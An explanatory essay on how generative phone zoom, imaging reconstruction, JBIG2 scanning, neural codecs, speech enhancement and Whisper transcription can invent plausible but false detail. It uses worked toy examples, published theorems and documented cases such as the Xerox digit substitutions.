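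Google's phone turned off the diffusion model when it detected a person in the shot, to avoid "inaccurate representation", according to Android Authority's article on the 100x zoom. That was sensible, because changing someone's features can make them look like a different person. The same reasoning would apply to street signs, since changing the letters can change what a sign says, but the phone still used the model on text.

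The first samples were poor at 100x. Android Authority's *The first Pixel 10 Pro Res Zoom samples show up online* (2025) describes pictures a Reddit user took in a shop. At 30x, a picture of the video-game character Mario came out cleaner. At 100x, the artwork on display turned into sharp-edged blobs and the lettering no longer resembled the English alphabet. In a 100x photo of a passenger jet taken by the technology site CNET, an engine was detached from the wing, while a city skyline at 30x looked better than before. AppleInsider reproduces tests by the writer John Scalzi, in which the phone could not resolve the text on some wooden signs but turned a blurry strawberry into a convincing one.

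The visible failures understate how much the model invents. Most people know what letters look like and that engines should touch the wing, so they notice mistakes in either at once. Few people could say whether the seeds on a particular strawberry are in the right places, so a strawberry that looks right doesn't show that the model is more reliable for strawberries than for signs.

The Pixel 11 Pro, released in August 2026, extends the zoom to 120x. For *The Pixel 11 Pro's 120x zoom is ridiculous*, Bhutani (2026) tested the larger XL model for a week. In good light, the phone made the sign on a stone building readable from across a large park lawn at less than the full 120x. It also drew a faint pattern on the panes of a window beside the door, but Bhutani looked more closely at the building and found no such pattern. On a 500-year-old step well, the zoom brought out the grooves of a floral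 carving that would otherwise have been hard to see, but it smoothed over the dark interior.

Results were much worse in dim light. Bhutani photographed a can from across a fairly dark room, and the text on it came out as gibberish, as did a distant road sign and other text in the room. This would be expected if the letters on the stone building covered enough cells, with enough light, to be told apart in the reading, while those on the can did not.

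These tests measure accuracy rather than tracking, because Bhutani could not change the sign and check whether the picture changed with it. Large lettering in daylight would probably pass that counterfactual test. The window pane is a failure, at least for patterns that faint, because the phone added a pattern where none existed.

When a phone camera's model turns blurred text into gibberish, viewers can see the error, so nobody will act on a road sign that isn't in any alphabet. A future model that spells better might do more harm by turning the same blur into a real word that may be wrong. The picture would score higher on most measures of quality, but viewers would lose their only warning that the text was invented.

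One safeguard is to keep a version of the picture that the model hasn't altered. According to Android Authority, the Pixel 10 Pro saves one beside the generated picture and marks the generated file as altered by AI. The saved version has still gone through the phone's usual processing, but it lets the owner see which details the diffusion step added. The evidence for the Pixel 11 Pro is less direct. Bhutani's article includes a zoomed picture of the Qutub Minar, a minaret in Delhi, labelled as non-generative. The phone can evidently produce such a picture, but the label doesn't show whether the phone saves one every time.

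The safeguard only helps people who know to look. During a partial lunar eclipse in August 2026, many new owners of the Pixel 11 Pro posted strikingly sharp pictures of it. *Pixel 11 Pro Owners Are Roasting Its AI Pro Zoom Feature* (Kellen, 2026) reports that many of them believed the camera had captured that detail, and that other users mocked them for it. One Pixel 10 Pro owner posted a picture from before and after processing, and the earlier version was far less impressive.

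A lunar eclipse is also a harder case than an ordinary full Moon, because people want to record the edge of the Earth's shadow, which moves from minute to minute. A model can supply the unchanging craters from its training, but it has to get the shadow from the sensor data. It may do so quite well, because the shadow is large and high in contrast, but viewers can't tell whether it did from the sharpness of the picture.

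### What makers and critics think a photograph is

Google has been fairly open about this. On its sales page, it says that generative AI rebuilds the distant scene with "new, detail-rich pixels", and that the feature is about "intelligently creating" photos as well as enhancing them. On the same page, it recommends the feature for photographing a school play or the details of a historic building. Somebody who reads only the recommendations could easily think the camera captured all the detail in the photo.

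Isaac Reynolds, who manages the Pixel camera at Google, gave a fuller defence in his interview with WBUR. He called a picture "a piece of communication", a story that one person tells another by sharing it. He was defending Google's photo-editing tools rather than its zoom, but he also described a prior clearly. He said that an algorithm filling a gap in a brick wall has learned from millions of images that what lies between bricks is usually more brick. That is a reasonable guess, but it can't show whether one of the bricks is cracked.

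Reynolds' view works for a birthday party, where the person sharing the picture was there and remembers it. It works much less well for a 100x zoom. Android Authority seems to defend such pictures by pointing out that the photographer's own eyes couldn't see what was there at that distance either. But this means the photographer has no memory of the window panes to compare with the picture. The picture is their only source of information about the panes, so it needs to be a record of what was there if anyone is going to rely on it.

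In 2023 Samsung defended its Moon pictures by saying that the phone enhances a real capture and that users can switch the enhancement off. Laptop Mag was sympathetic, arguing that most people take snapshots, that portrait modes already add artificial blur, and that anyone who wants an unembellished picture can use Samsung's Expert RAW app. These points are true, but they don't answer Peng's complaint that Huawei advertised the added detail as a property of the zoom.

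AppleInsider sharply contrasts Apple with Google, saying that Apple's software works only with data the camera captures. This is the outlet's judgement, not Apple's statement, and it goes too far. If deep learning does the demosaicing on the iPhone 17 Pro, as Lux reported, then its pictures also depend partly on a learned prior. But the amount of invention still matters, and a demosaicing model fills gaps one cell wide between real measurements, while a 100x zoom may have to fill in a whole window.

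Kellen leans towards the view that generated zooms are not real photos. Android Authority worries more that if people accept invented detail at 30x, a manufacturer may start to use it at 10x, where owners still expect the camera to show them what is there. The second concern seems more useful, because few people who know how a phone makes a 120x picture will be badly misled by it, but they can't make allowances for a model that runs at every zoom level without their knowledge.

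Delbracio and colleagues warned in 2021, before any of the Pixel disputes, that manufacturers tune phone cameras to produce pleasing pictures, whereas doctors and scientists need informative ones. Their example was the California wildfires, when smoke turned the sky dark orange and nearly all cameras failed to capture its true colour. The problem lay mainly in the software rather than the sensors. The software adjusted the picture towards a normal-looking scene, based on what it had learned or what its engineers had assumed.

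## Hallucination in reconstructed images, defined mathematically

Phone cameras can lose the orange of a smoky sky, blur the detail of a building at night, or draw a pattern on a plain window pane. The pattern is a hallucination because it looks like part of the window, whereas blur is recognizable as an error. The term also covers processing that removes something real and leaves a believable surface in its place.

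*Hallucination-Aware Diffusion Sampling for Inverse Problems via Robust Prior Updates* (Jin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sets three conditions for hallucinated content. The reconstruction must have introduced the content or greatly amplified it, the content must look meaningful rather than like random noise, and it must disagree with the true scene. Blur, missing texture and slightly wrong brightness therefore don't count. The paper also distinguishes visible artefacts, which a viewer can often spot from the output alone, from plausible details that only a comparison with the true scene would expose. The Pixel 10's gibberish lettering is a visible artefact, while the pattern on the pane is a plausible detail.

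### What the instrument cannot register

The toy sensor that adds up the brightness of two points reads 10 for the scene (9,1). If the first point brightens by 1 and the second dims by 1, the sensor still reads 10. The null space, or kernel, of an instrument is the set of all changes to the scene that leave the reading the same.

Real instruments have large null spaces. If an MRI scanner skips two thirds of its samples, any image made up only of the skipped wave patterns is in the null space. Some other changes to the image alter the reading by less than the noise does, so in practice they can't be detected either.

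Bhadra, Kelkar and colleagues (2020), in *On hallucinations in tomographic image reconstruction*, used the null space to split every image into two parts. The scene (9,1) is the sum of (5,5), which comes from sharing the reading equally between the points, and (4,−4), which is in the null space. The reading determines (5,5), but (4,−4) has to come from the prior. Errors split in the same way. If the true scene is (9,1), three possible outputs compare as follows:

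| Output | Reading it would give | Error in the measured part | Error in the null space |
|---|---|---|---|
| (10,2) | 12 | (1,1) | (0,0) |
| (1,9) | 10 | (0,0) | (−8,8) |
| (5,5) | 10 | (0,0) | (−4,4) |

A data consistency check detects an error only in (10,2). Software can repair that output without knowing the scene, by subtracting 1 from each value so that the total is 10 again. This correction doesn't help with (1,9), because its total already matches the reading. Calculating the null-space error requires knowing the true scene.

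Bhadra and colleagues count a null-space error as a hallucination only where the method has put something in the null space. The output (5,5) has no null-space component, so under their definition it contains an error but no hallucination. That seems right for a method that doesn't fill in what the measurements leave undetermined. But under the same definition, a method could blur away a small lesion without hallucinating.

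To compare priors, they simulated MRI scans that kept a third of the samples. They trained a neural network on 2,500 images of adult brains and compared it with two methods that learn nothing from other people's scans. In the regions where null-space errors formed coherent structures, they scored how closely each output resembled the true image, with 1 as a perfect match. On new adult brains, the network's median score was 0.84, against 0.71 and 0.73 for the other methods. On children's brains from a study of epilepsy surgery, it scored 0.75, against 0.73 and 0.76. The network lost its advantage, and in at least one image it drew false structures that the other methods didn't. Each test set contained only 69 images, and the children's scans also came from different machines, so the results don't show whether age, surgery or equipment caused the drop.

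Jin and colleagues explain how invented content can remain even when a diffusion model uses the reading. Many such methods alternate between a prior step, which makes the image look more typical, and a correction step, which adjusts it to better match the reading. The correction does not constrain the null space, so what the prior step puts there tends to stay. In one example, a standard method restoring a blurred face added part of a pair of glasses that the reading did not support.

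Their remedy stabilizes the prior step and leaves the correction unchanged. They tested it on photographs of faces with a large square blanked out, and showed people the results beside the original photographs. When people had a clear preference, they chose the new method's version 91.1% of the time. Its guesses are evidently better, but they are still guesses, because the reading contains nothing from behind the square.

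### When a detail moves onto the wrong image

Bhadra and colleagues' definition needs the true scene and a linear instrument, meaning one whose reading of two scenes added together is the sum of its readings of each. Iagaru and colleagues wanted a test that works without the true scene. They define hallucination as "detail transfer". Let x be the true scene and d a detail, such as a cyst, that is not in x. The scene x + d must also be plausible. A method transfers d onto x if, given readings of x, it returns images within some distance η of x + d and at least η from x. In the toy case, x could be (1,9) and d (8,−8), so x + d is (9,1). Adding d can also remove something, such as by replacing a cyst with healthy tissue.

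Suppose the noise is never larger than ε, and the method's outputs always pass the data consistency check. Then the method can only transfer details that satisfy

|f(x + d) − f(x)| ≤ 2ε

Noise moves the reading at most ε from f(x). The output x + d passes the check only if f(x + d) is also within ε of the reading, so f(x) and f(x + d) can differ by at most 2ε. A data consistency check therefore rules out any invented detail that would change f(x) by more than 2ε, which is a real but incomplete protection.

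Iagaru and colleagues then prove that a method whose outputs are realistic and consistent transfers detail if and only if it is too accurate on the scene that contains the detail. Here, "too accurate" means that, given noisy readings of x + d, the method returns x + d itself at least once and always stays within η of it, where η is at most half the size of d. With the toy sensor, a method that always recovers (9,1) has to return (9,1) whenever the reading is 10, so it must also return (9,1) when the scene is (1,9).

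An engineer can predict this kind of hallucination without knowing the true scene behind a particular reading. If a method reconstructs a brain image with a cyst very accurately, the engineer checks whether the same image without the cyst would also be plausible and give nearly the same reading. If so, the method will add cysts to images of healthy brains that give such readings.

*The troublesome kernel* (2020), an earlier paper by two of the same researchers and others, proved that a method that is too accurate on one image can transfer details from it to another. It also showed that a method that is too accurate on two or more images may instead become unstable, so that a tiny change in the reading produces a large change in the picture. Standard training can encourage both problems, because it rewards accuracy on the training images whether or not the readings justify it.

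### A ceiling and a floor for invented detail

The feasible set for a reading of 10 contains two scenes, (9,1) and (1,9). The distance between them is the square root of 8² + 8², or about 11.3. Iagaru and colleagues call the greatest distance between any two members of a feasible set its diameter. The largest diameter over all possible readings is the worst-case kernel size.

This number limits how much a method can invent. If the method's output is plausible and consistent with the reading, it belongs to the same feasible set as the true scene, so the two can't be further apart than the set's diameter. A hospital that knew the worst-case kernel size for its scanner could say that no such method would invent a detail larger than that.

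A method's worst-case error is at least half the diameter. Let a and b be the two scenes furthest apart, and let z be the one answer the method gives for both. The distances from z to a and from z to b add up to at least the diameter, so at least one of them must be half the diameter or more. In the toy case, (5,5) is half the diameter, about 5.7, from both scenes. The answer (9,1) is exactly right for one scene and wrong by the full diameter, about 11.3, for the other.

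If the output must also be a plausible scene, then whenever the true scene is the distant one, the difference between it and the output is a realistic false detail. Iagaru and colleagues therefore proved that any realistic and consistent method that gives one answer, or a tight cluster of answers, will hallucinate for some scene whenever more than one scene fits the reading. They call the unavoidable details small, meaning smaller than half the diameter, which can be large if the reading is poor. A similar proof covers methods whose outputs barely change when the noise changes, so training a network on noisy examples to make it robust doesn't protect it from hallucinating.

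The theorem is about whether such a scene exists, not how often it occurs. If (1,9) turned up once in a million readings, a method that always answered (9,1) would still count as hallucinating, although hardly anyone would be harmed. Iagaru and colleagues deliberately avoid probabilities because a wrong assumption about which scenes are common can distort the result. Without probabilities, their bounds can't provide an error rate.

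Under this definition, a method hallucinates only if every output lies near the false scene. A method that returns both (9,1) and (1,9) for the same reading has therefore not hallucinated, and the user can see that the reading is ambiguous. Running a diffusion model repeatedly can produce both answers, but if a product displays only the first result, the user cannot see the ambiguity.

No complete set of plausible images exists, so Iagaru and colleagues estimate the diameter from an archive. They run every archived image through the forward model, collect those that match a given reading to within the noise, and take the largest difference between any two as the estimate. The archive will usually lack the most extreme scenes, so this can only underestimate the true diameter. Half the estimate is still a valid lower bound on the worst error of any method, but the full estimate isn't a safe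 upper bound.

### Digits, satellite pictures and brains

Iagaru and colleagues first tried the theory on a public collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. They shrank each digit from 28 by 28 pixels to a blurry 12 by 12, and trained networks to restore the originals at noise levels of 0, 0.3 and 0.6. Without noise, no two digits in the collection shrink to exactly the same picture, so the worst-case kernel size is zero. The network trained without noise restored the first 100 test digits almost perfectly, including the 1s, 3s and 4s that the researchers had left out of its training.

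The networks trained with noise invented strokes, and the errors were more frequent and more severe at a noise level of 0.6 than at 0.3. The most similar shrunken digits differ by only 0.2 to 0.4 on the same scale, so even the lower noise level makes some of them impossible to tell apart. One 4 came out as a clean 9. When the researchers fed the network 50 noisy versions of that false 9, it still produced legible 9s, so it reconstructed the 9 reliably despite getting the similar 4 wrong. People counted the hallucinations by eye, and some cases were ambiguous.

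The satellite experiment is closer to a practical use. The European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph the Earth with pixels 10 metres across. The researchers studied a diffusion model that sharpens these images to 2.5 metres, which means producing 16 values for every one the satellite recorded. To find out what the recorded values could miss, they took a detail from one image, kept only the part in the null space, and pasted that part into another image.

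The researchers could change the apparent condition of some buildings in the sharpened image almost perfectly while still matching the 10-metre pixels. Those pixels don't show whether the buildings are in good repair, so any method that shows them crisply is guessing at their condition. When the researchers tried to remove a group of houses, the houses only blurred, because removing them completely would have changed the 10-metre pixel values. Any method that passes the data consistency check will draw some structure there. A sharpened picture can therefore be good evidence that a settlement exists without being evidence of the condition of its roofs.

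The researchers also cut 179 high-resolution images into more than 160,000 small patches, which gave them enough matching readings to estimate the floor directly. The diffusion model's errors were close to that floor, which suggests that the model was returning an answer near the middle of the feasible set, like (5,5), rather than a sharp guess.

For brain scans, they simulated a scanner with a single receiver coil and eightfold acceleration. They searched more than 16,500 images for two that would give the same reading and found none. A trained network could tell apart even the closest pairs, so they again built pairs by pasting. In four of their five examples, the altered brain looked realistic and the network's reconstruction didn't show the change. The changes were added blood vessels, missing vessels, an altered ventricle (a fluid-filled space inside the brain) and a pineal cyst (a small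 sac near the brain's centre). The fifth detail, which doctors had labelled a mass, left a clear trace in the reading, so a consistent method could not have invented it in its original form.

In one case where the network missed a pasted change, the researchers repeated the reconstruction ten times with fresh noise. The outputs were about 90 times as far from the true image as from one another. A second scan of the same patient on the same settings would probably produce the same wrong image.

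They then replaced the ventricle automatically in 2,000 scans and kept 1,686 usable pairs. The network's worst errors were usually above the floor but of the same order of magnitude. These tests show which details can be invisible, but they don't measure how many real cysts the network would lose. Clinical scanners have many coils and usually run at a lower acceleration, which should leave fewer details invisible.

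### The price of looking real

The proof that hallucination is unavoidable covers only methods with realistic outputs. It doesn't apply to the answer (5,5), because no actual scene looks like that. Blau and Michaeli (2017) proved in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* that the conflict between accuracy and realism is general.

Suppose the scenes (9,1) and (1,9) are equally common. Answering (5,5) is wrong by 4 at each point, so the squared error is always 16 + 16 = 32. Picking one of the two scenes at random gives a squared error of 0 half the time and 64 + 64 = 128 the other half, for an average of 64. The random pick always looks like a real scene, but it doubles the average squared error, as the ideal diffusion model discussed earlier does.

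Blau and Michaeli call the average error distortion. They define realism, or perceptual quality, through a guessing game in which a judge sees a picture and has to say whether it is a natural image or the method's output. The best possible judge succeeds with probability

p = ½ + ½d

where d measures how much the collection of outputs differs from the collection of natural images, from 0 for identical collections to 1 for collections with nothing in common. A judge always recognises (5,5), so d is 1 and p is 100%. For the random pick d is 0, and the judge might as well toss a coin.

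They proved that once a method reaches the limit of what is possible, it can reduce its distortion only by making its pictures easier to tell from real ones, and it can make its pictures more realistic only by increasing its distortion. This is true of every measure of distortion, including those designed to match human vision, though the tradeoff is often milder for those. For squared error, a method can achieve perfect realism with at most twice the smallest possible error. The two-point example reaches that maximum.

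There are compromises between the extremes. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) gives the exact curve for squared error, which it credits to Freirich and colleagues:

D(P) = D\* + (max{P\* − P, 0})²

D is the smallest achievable error. P is the distance between the collection of outputs and the collection of real scenes, and it is zero when they match. D\* and P\* are the values for the averaging method, here 32 and about 5.7. A method could instead pick a scene at random and move halfway back towards (5,5), returning (7,3) or (3,7). Compared with averaging, this halves P and raises the error from 32 to 40. Returning the picked scene itself would bring P to zero and raise the error by another 24.

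Always choosing the most probable scene doesn't avoid the conflict. If (9,1) occurs 80% of the time, (1,9) disappears from the output. Blau and Michaeli showed this with handwritten digits mixed with some blank images. As they added noise, the method that chose the most probable original returned more and more blanks. In a medical archive, images of rare conditions would disappear.

They also compared 16 programs that enlarge photographs fourfold. None combined the lowest error with the highest realism. The most realistic programs had nearly 1.4 times the root-mean-square error of the most accurate, or about double the mean squared error, which the theorem allows.

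Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, connected this trade-off to hallucination. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as, roughly, how widely the possible scenes spread once the reading is known. They proved that a method with perfect perceptual quality has at least twice that uncertainty, and they link the increase to realistic details that the true image doesn't contain. Their measure of spread is hard to estimate for full-sized images, as Li, Rosellon-Inclan and colleagues (2025) point out in *CHEM*, so the result is more useful for explaining hallucination than for testing for it.

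These theorems don't show that blurry pictures are safe. A user who needs to know which point is brighter learns nothing from either (5,5) or a random pick. The error that realism adds depends on how ambiguous the reading is, because doubling a tiny error still leaves a tiny one. A phone photograph taken in daylight may therefore be both realistic and accurate, but one taken at 100x zoom at dusk can't be.

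### What counts as a hallucination

Researchers agree about clear cases, such as the invented pattern on the window pane, but have not settled on a definition. *HalluGen* (2025) reports that even experts disagree a good deal when they label hallucinations by hand.

Part of the dispute is about causes. *Deeper, Sharper, Faster* (2024) describes a network that restores images of distant galaxies. Some of its outputs contained small, star-like points that were missing from much longer exposures of the same sky. But the original images were also brighter at those spots than around them, perhaps because of noise, a faulty pixel or a cosmic ray hitting the sensor. When the researchers degraded clean images and restored them, no such points appeared.

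Bhadra and colleagues would probably not call these points hallucinations, because they use the term only for errors caused by the prior. In their simulation, a disturbance in the readings produced a false structure in the output of all three methods, and they excluded it for that reason. The philosopher Rathkopf (2025), in *Hallucination, reliability, and the role of generative AI in science*, describes hallucinations as incorrect but superficially plausible outputs, which would include the false stars. Jin and colleagues' definition might include them too if the network had greatly amplified the bright pixels. An astronomer counting stars gets the wrong number whatever the cause, but an engineer needs to know the cause to decide whether to correct the sensor data or retrain the network.

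Li and colleagues define hallucination statistically instead. They break images into features of different sizes and directions, then use examples with known answers to measure how far the network's value for each feature usually is from the true one. An error well beyond that range counts as a hallucination. They found that networks with similar overall accuracy can differ in how much they hallucinate, so an accuracy score can't replace a separate check for hallucination. The definition will miss some serious mistakes when a network has large errors everywhere, because its usual range of error will be wide.

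Any definition based on distance also depends on where the distance is measured. A false lesion of 100 pixels covers about 0.1% of a 320 × 320 brain image, so it hardly changes an average over the whole image. Iagaru and colleagues therefore measure the error only in the region in question. They accept that no single threshold separates hallucinations from harmless errors, and leave specialists in each field to decide which sizes of error matter.

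The intended use affects the choice of method as well as the threshold. Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) proved in *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff* that no method can in general minimise distortion, unrealistic appearance and classification errors together. In the example where (9,1) occurs 80% of the time and (1,9) the other 20%, always naming the first point as the brighter one gives the wrong answer 20% of the time. A perfectly realistic method has to return (1,9) in 20% of cases and has to pick those cases at random, so anyone who judges from its images will be wrong 32% of the time.

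But if the definition depends entirely on use, a manufacturer could keep its errors from counting as hallucinations by claiming a less demanding use. It seems clearer to treat whether a feature is in the scene as a matter of fact, and only the seriousness of the mistake as dependent on the user. The factual question still has to specify a level of detail. Few people would call a photograph of a lawn false because the blades of grass are in the wrong places, but a forensic examiner looking for a footprint in that lawn would need them to be right.

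## Changed words and numbers in processed speech and compressed images

How much detail a picture of a lawn has to get right depends on who is looking at it, but a 6 that has turned into an 8 is wrong for every reader. Processing can change writing or speech in this way and still leave the page or the voice perfectly clear. The best-documented case involves an office scanner that used no learned model.

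### The Xerox scanners

In *Xerox scanners/photocopiers randomly alter numbers in scanned documents*, the computer scientist David Kriesel describes scanning a building plan in July 2013. On the copy, one room was labelled about 22 square metres, while the much larger room next to it was labelled 14. Three labels on the plan were wrong. The Xerox WorkCentre 7535 made the same errors every time, while the 7556 made different ones on each of three runs. In an older scan of a cost table, a 65 had become an 85, which was noticed only because such tables usually list figures in ascending order.

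The scanners had text recognition switched off, so they had not misread anything. They had saved the pages in JBIG2, a compression format for black-and-white images. It can make files of printed text very small, because a page of text repeats the same shapes many times:

1. The software cuts the page into small patches, roughly one per character.
2. It compares each patch with the ones it has already stored.
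3. If a stored patch is close enough, the software saves only a reference to it and the position on the page.
4. The reader's computer rebuilds the page by pasting the stored patches into place.

This is called pattern matching and substitution. A variant, soft pattern matching, also saves the differences between each patch and its replacement, so the computer can restore the page exactly. Kriesel thinks Xerox left out that correction.

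The result depends on how closely two shapes must match before the software merges them. Kriesel's test page used 7-point type, in which a digit is about 14 pixels tall at 200 dots per inch. At that size, a 6 and an 8 differ by a handful of pixels at the upper right, and two scans of the same 6 can differ by nearly as many because of dust and ragged edges. A limit loose enough to merge all the 6s may therefore merge some 6s with 8s. The software was in effect running a data consistency check, but it counted differing pixels, which does not ensure that the reader sees the right digit.

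The false 8 looked right because it was a real 8 copied from elsewhere on the page, in the same font and ink. The prior here was an engineer's assumption that nearly identical shapes are the same character, and a learned prior can cause the same kind of error. Pages with a 6 or an 8 in that spot could produce identical files, so no later software can recover the original digit. Kriesel, who calls his legal analysis amateurish, concludes that the reused patches have no value as evidence of the original, even in scans without errors.

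Xerox's support staff had never heard of the problem, although the company's manuals and a notice in the machine's settings warned that the smallest-file mode, labelled "normal", could substitute characters. On 7 August Rick Dastin, a Xerox vice president, wrote in *Update on Scanning Issue* that customers "will not see a character substitution issue" at the factory settings, which used the middle quality level. Two days later Kriesel got wrong digits at that level, at a resolution above the factory minimum. On 11 August Dastin acknowledged that a software bug could cause substitutions even in the highest-quality mode. According to Kriesel, the bug was eight years old and affected hundreds of thousands of machines.

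Before the bug was confirmed, Dastin had defended the smallest-file mode by saying that some customers only need low-quality images for quick visual reference. That defense relies on the decision standard, and it would be reasonable if everyone who used the mode had known its limits. A reader of the company's blog who supported about 500 Xerox copiers for a Canadian city replied that the department approving building designs used them to keep its records.

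Even after admitting the bug, Xerox (2013) told customers that substitution was unlikely with "normal office documents", as opposed to "stress documents" with small fonts or stray pixels. But building plans are ordinary documents, and they have small fonts. The first patches came out on 22 August. In a comment under Xerox's *Scanning Software Patches Ready* (2013), an employee reported visiting a customer who had doubted the patch and finding no more substitutions on the customer's machine. The patch could not repair old scans, though, and Kriesel notes that Xerox had no central list of customers, so nobody knew how many machines still needed it.

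According to the PDF Association, an industry body, Germany's federal office for information security (BSI) banned pattern matching and soft pattern matching in its rules for organisations that scan paper records and then destroy the originals. The association says the ban took effect on 16 March 2015 and was mandatory for federal agencies. The 2017 version of the BSI guideline forbids "symbol coding" in general, because faulty matching can change the meaning of a page and because, even when the software works correctly, nobody can reliably establish that the scan agrees with the paper.

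The same guideline accepts other lossy compression methods, so it allows a somewhat blurred scan but forbids even a sharp one that may contain the wrong character. The ban includes the soft variant. That method can restore every pixel, but a clerk with only the finished file can't easily tell whether the software saved all the corrections needed to do so.

### Image codecs that redraw the picture

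A codec is a pair of programs, an encoder that shrinks a file and a decoder that restores it. The JPEG codec splits a picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of simple wave patterns, and rounds off the amount of each pattern. Heavy rounding makes the blocks visible.

In a neural codec, networks take over most of these steps. An encoder network turns the picture into a much smaller set of numbers, called the latent representation, and rounds them. A second network predicts how often each value will occur, which lets the software store common values in fewer bits. The decoder network then synthesises a picture from the rounded numbers. During training, developers penalise the system for using bits and for producing a picture that differs from the original:

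loss = bits used + λ × (squared error + w × perceptual error)

Here λ sets how much quality matters relative to file size, and w sets how much a natural look matters. Raising w lets the decoder fill in more of the detail lost in rounding, as a generative zoom does.

In *A Taxonomy of Miscompressions*, Hofer and Böhme (2024) compressed a 4.1-megabyte picture to 159 kilobytes with HiFiC, a codec that uses a generative network as its decoder. A small part of the original contained the number 2264-7668. The decompressed picture showed 2254-7664 in legible digits, and Google's text-recognition software read the same wrong number. In a JPEG of almost the same size, the digits were hard to read, which would at least discourage people from relying on them.

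They call such an error a miscompression, and define it by whether an observer would describe the relevant part of the picture differently after compression. They sort their examples by what happened to the image:

| Type | What changes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amplitude | The strength of brightness, colour or fine detail | A car's brake lights go out; the cross vanishes from a church tower; people vanish from a park |
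| Geometry | Position, angle or outline | A French flag looks like graffiti on the wall behind it; a leaf looks like a crack in the floor |
| Shape | One form turns into another | An 8 becomes a 6; arrow-shaped traffic lights become round ones |

A separate label marks cases that involve a symbol, such as a letter, a road sign or a wedding ring. Changing a few pixels of a plant rarely matters, but turning a green arrow into a round green light changes what drivers are allowed to do.

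The two researchers inspected 552 decompressed images by eye and found miscompressions with all five codecs they tried. They were looking for examples, so their work doesn't show how often the errors occur. Pictures of one large object against a plain background were less prone to these errors. A codec based on a diffusion model tended to visibly wreck text, much as the Pixel 10's zoom did.

Compression has an advantage over zoom and accelerated scanning because the encoder has the original. Before anyone discards the original, the encoder can decode its own file, compare the two versions and use more bits wherever they differ in meaning. Hofer and Böhme suggest detectors for such differences, including text recognition run on both versions. But a detector finds only the kinds of change its developers anticipated. When Hofer and Böhme asked ChatGPT to describe a church tower, its description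 no longer mentioned the cross after compression, but its description of a watch stayed the same even though the watch's lit display had gone dark.

They were especially worried about JPEG AI, a neural image compression standard that the JPEG committee was still preparing when they wrote. An article introducing the standard gave surveillance and self-driving cars as prominent uses. The examples they gave come from other codecs, so they show a risk of neural compression in general but don't establish how JPEG AI behaves. They advised keeping neural compression out of safety and security work and, in other work, recording its use in the file's metadata.

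### Speech enhancement that changes words

Learned noise suppression now runs in video-call software and some hearing aids. Many systems work by masking, which divides the sound into short time slices and narrow frequency bands, then turns down the pieces that seem to be mostly noise. Masking can remove a quiet consonant, such as the t in "can't", but it has little ability to add one.

Generative speech enhancement can add a word that was never spoken, because it produces new speech that resembles the clean recordings it was trained on. It helps most when noise has completely buried part of the voice, but it is also riskiest there, since several words may fit what is left. *ArtiFree* (2025) lists the errors that diffusion-based enhancers make, which include inserted or substituted phonemes (the sounds that distinguish words) as well as false breathing and hissing. *PASE* (2025) separates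 linguistic hallucinations, which change phonemes, from acoustic ones, which lose fine detail of the voice. A listener might notice that a friend's voice sounds odd, but would have no such clue that an ordinary word in a normal voice was wrong.

People on a call usually can't compare what they hear with the original, because the software often processes the sound before sending it. A hearing-aid wearer may also hear some of the original sound, but has no recording to check afterwards. It is hard to say how often callers or wearers hear the wrong word, because researchers mostly test enhancement on clean recordings with added noise. The clean recordings give researchers a reference, but the tests are less realistic.

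Most scores for processed sound do little to help find wrong words. Suppose a nurse says "She can't take penicillin" on a noisy line. In many American accents, "can" and "can't" differ mainly in the final t. One enhancer returns a clean, natural voice saying "She can take penicillin", while another keeps every word but leaves a faint hiss.

One common score compares the waveform with a clean reference and reports the ratio of the speech's energy to the error's energy, in decibels. A t is short and quiet, so assume that it holds a thousandth of the sentence's energy, and that B's hiss amounts to a hundredth:

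A: 10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.001) = 30 dB
B: 10 × log₁₀(1 / 0.01) = 20 dB

A scores 10 decibels better, even though its sentence could lead someone to give a patient a dangerous drug. The score measures energy, and the meaning of a sentence can depend on a very small part of that energy.

A second family of scores needs no reference. Programs such as UTMOS and DistillMOS predict how listeners would rate a recording's quality on a five-point scale. They would probably score A higher as well, because it has no hiss and nothing in it sounds wrong. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) describes a real case in which an enhancer filled silent stretches with meaningless sounds and the result still scored 4.01 on UTMOS, in the top 39%. *Are These Even Words?* (2025) found the same weakness in DistillMOS with a system that generates speech from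 video of a speaker's lips. The system lost part of what the speaker had said but still scored high because its sound was consistently clean.

Phoneme checks detect changed words more directly. Software transcribes the reference and the output into phonemes. The phoneme error rate is the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the number of phonemes in the reference. "She can't take penicillin" has 18 phonemes and A drops one, so A's rate is 1/18, or 5.6%. B's rate is 0.

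The word error rate does the same with words:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S, D and I are the numbers of substituted, deleted and inserted words and N is the number of words in the reference. A gets one word in four wrong, or 25%. Both checks rank B first, but they work as averages. If this were the only mistake in a call of 1,500 words, A's word error rate would be 0.07%, which looks excellent. A tester who cares about meaning should also report errors separately for the words that can reverse it, such as negations, numbers and drug names.

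The transcription software used in these checks can itself make mistakes. A recogniser that favours likely sentences may correct a garbled word and hide the enhancer's error, which is one reason to compare phonemes as well as words. Both comparisons also need a clean reference, which nobody has for a real call. *Confidence-based Filtering* therefore uses the enhancement model's own confidence in the sounds it generates, and reports that this tracks the reference-based scores well and catches errors that UTMOS misses. This should help when the model gives two words similar probabilities, but it will help less when training has led the model to strongly favour a word the speaker didn't say.

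### Transcripts of things nobody said

Speech recognition turns sound into text, so readers have no odd sound to alert them to errors. The most studied system is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022 and many other products build on. Whisper predicts each piece of text from the audio and the text it has already produced. If the audio contains little speech, Whisper can still produce a fluent sentence from the earlier text and patterns learned in training.

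Koenecke and colleagues (2024) brought the problem to wide attention. *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) reports that they used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips from AphasiaBank, an archive that includes many recordings of people with aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole phrases or sentences with no basis in the audio. Of these, 38% were harmful, for example because they added violence, invented associations or implied a false authority. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) reports that the rate was higher in recordings with long pauses or weak voices, so people who speak haltingly may be more exposed to these errors.

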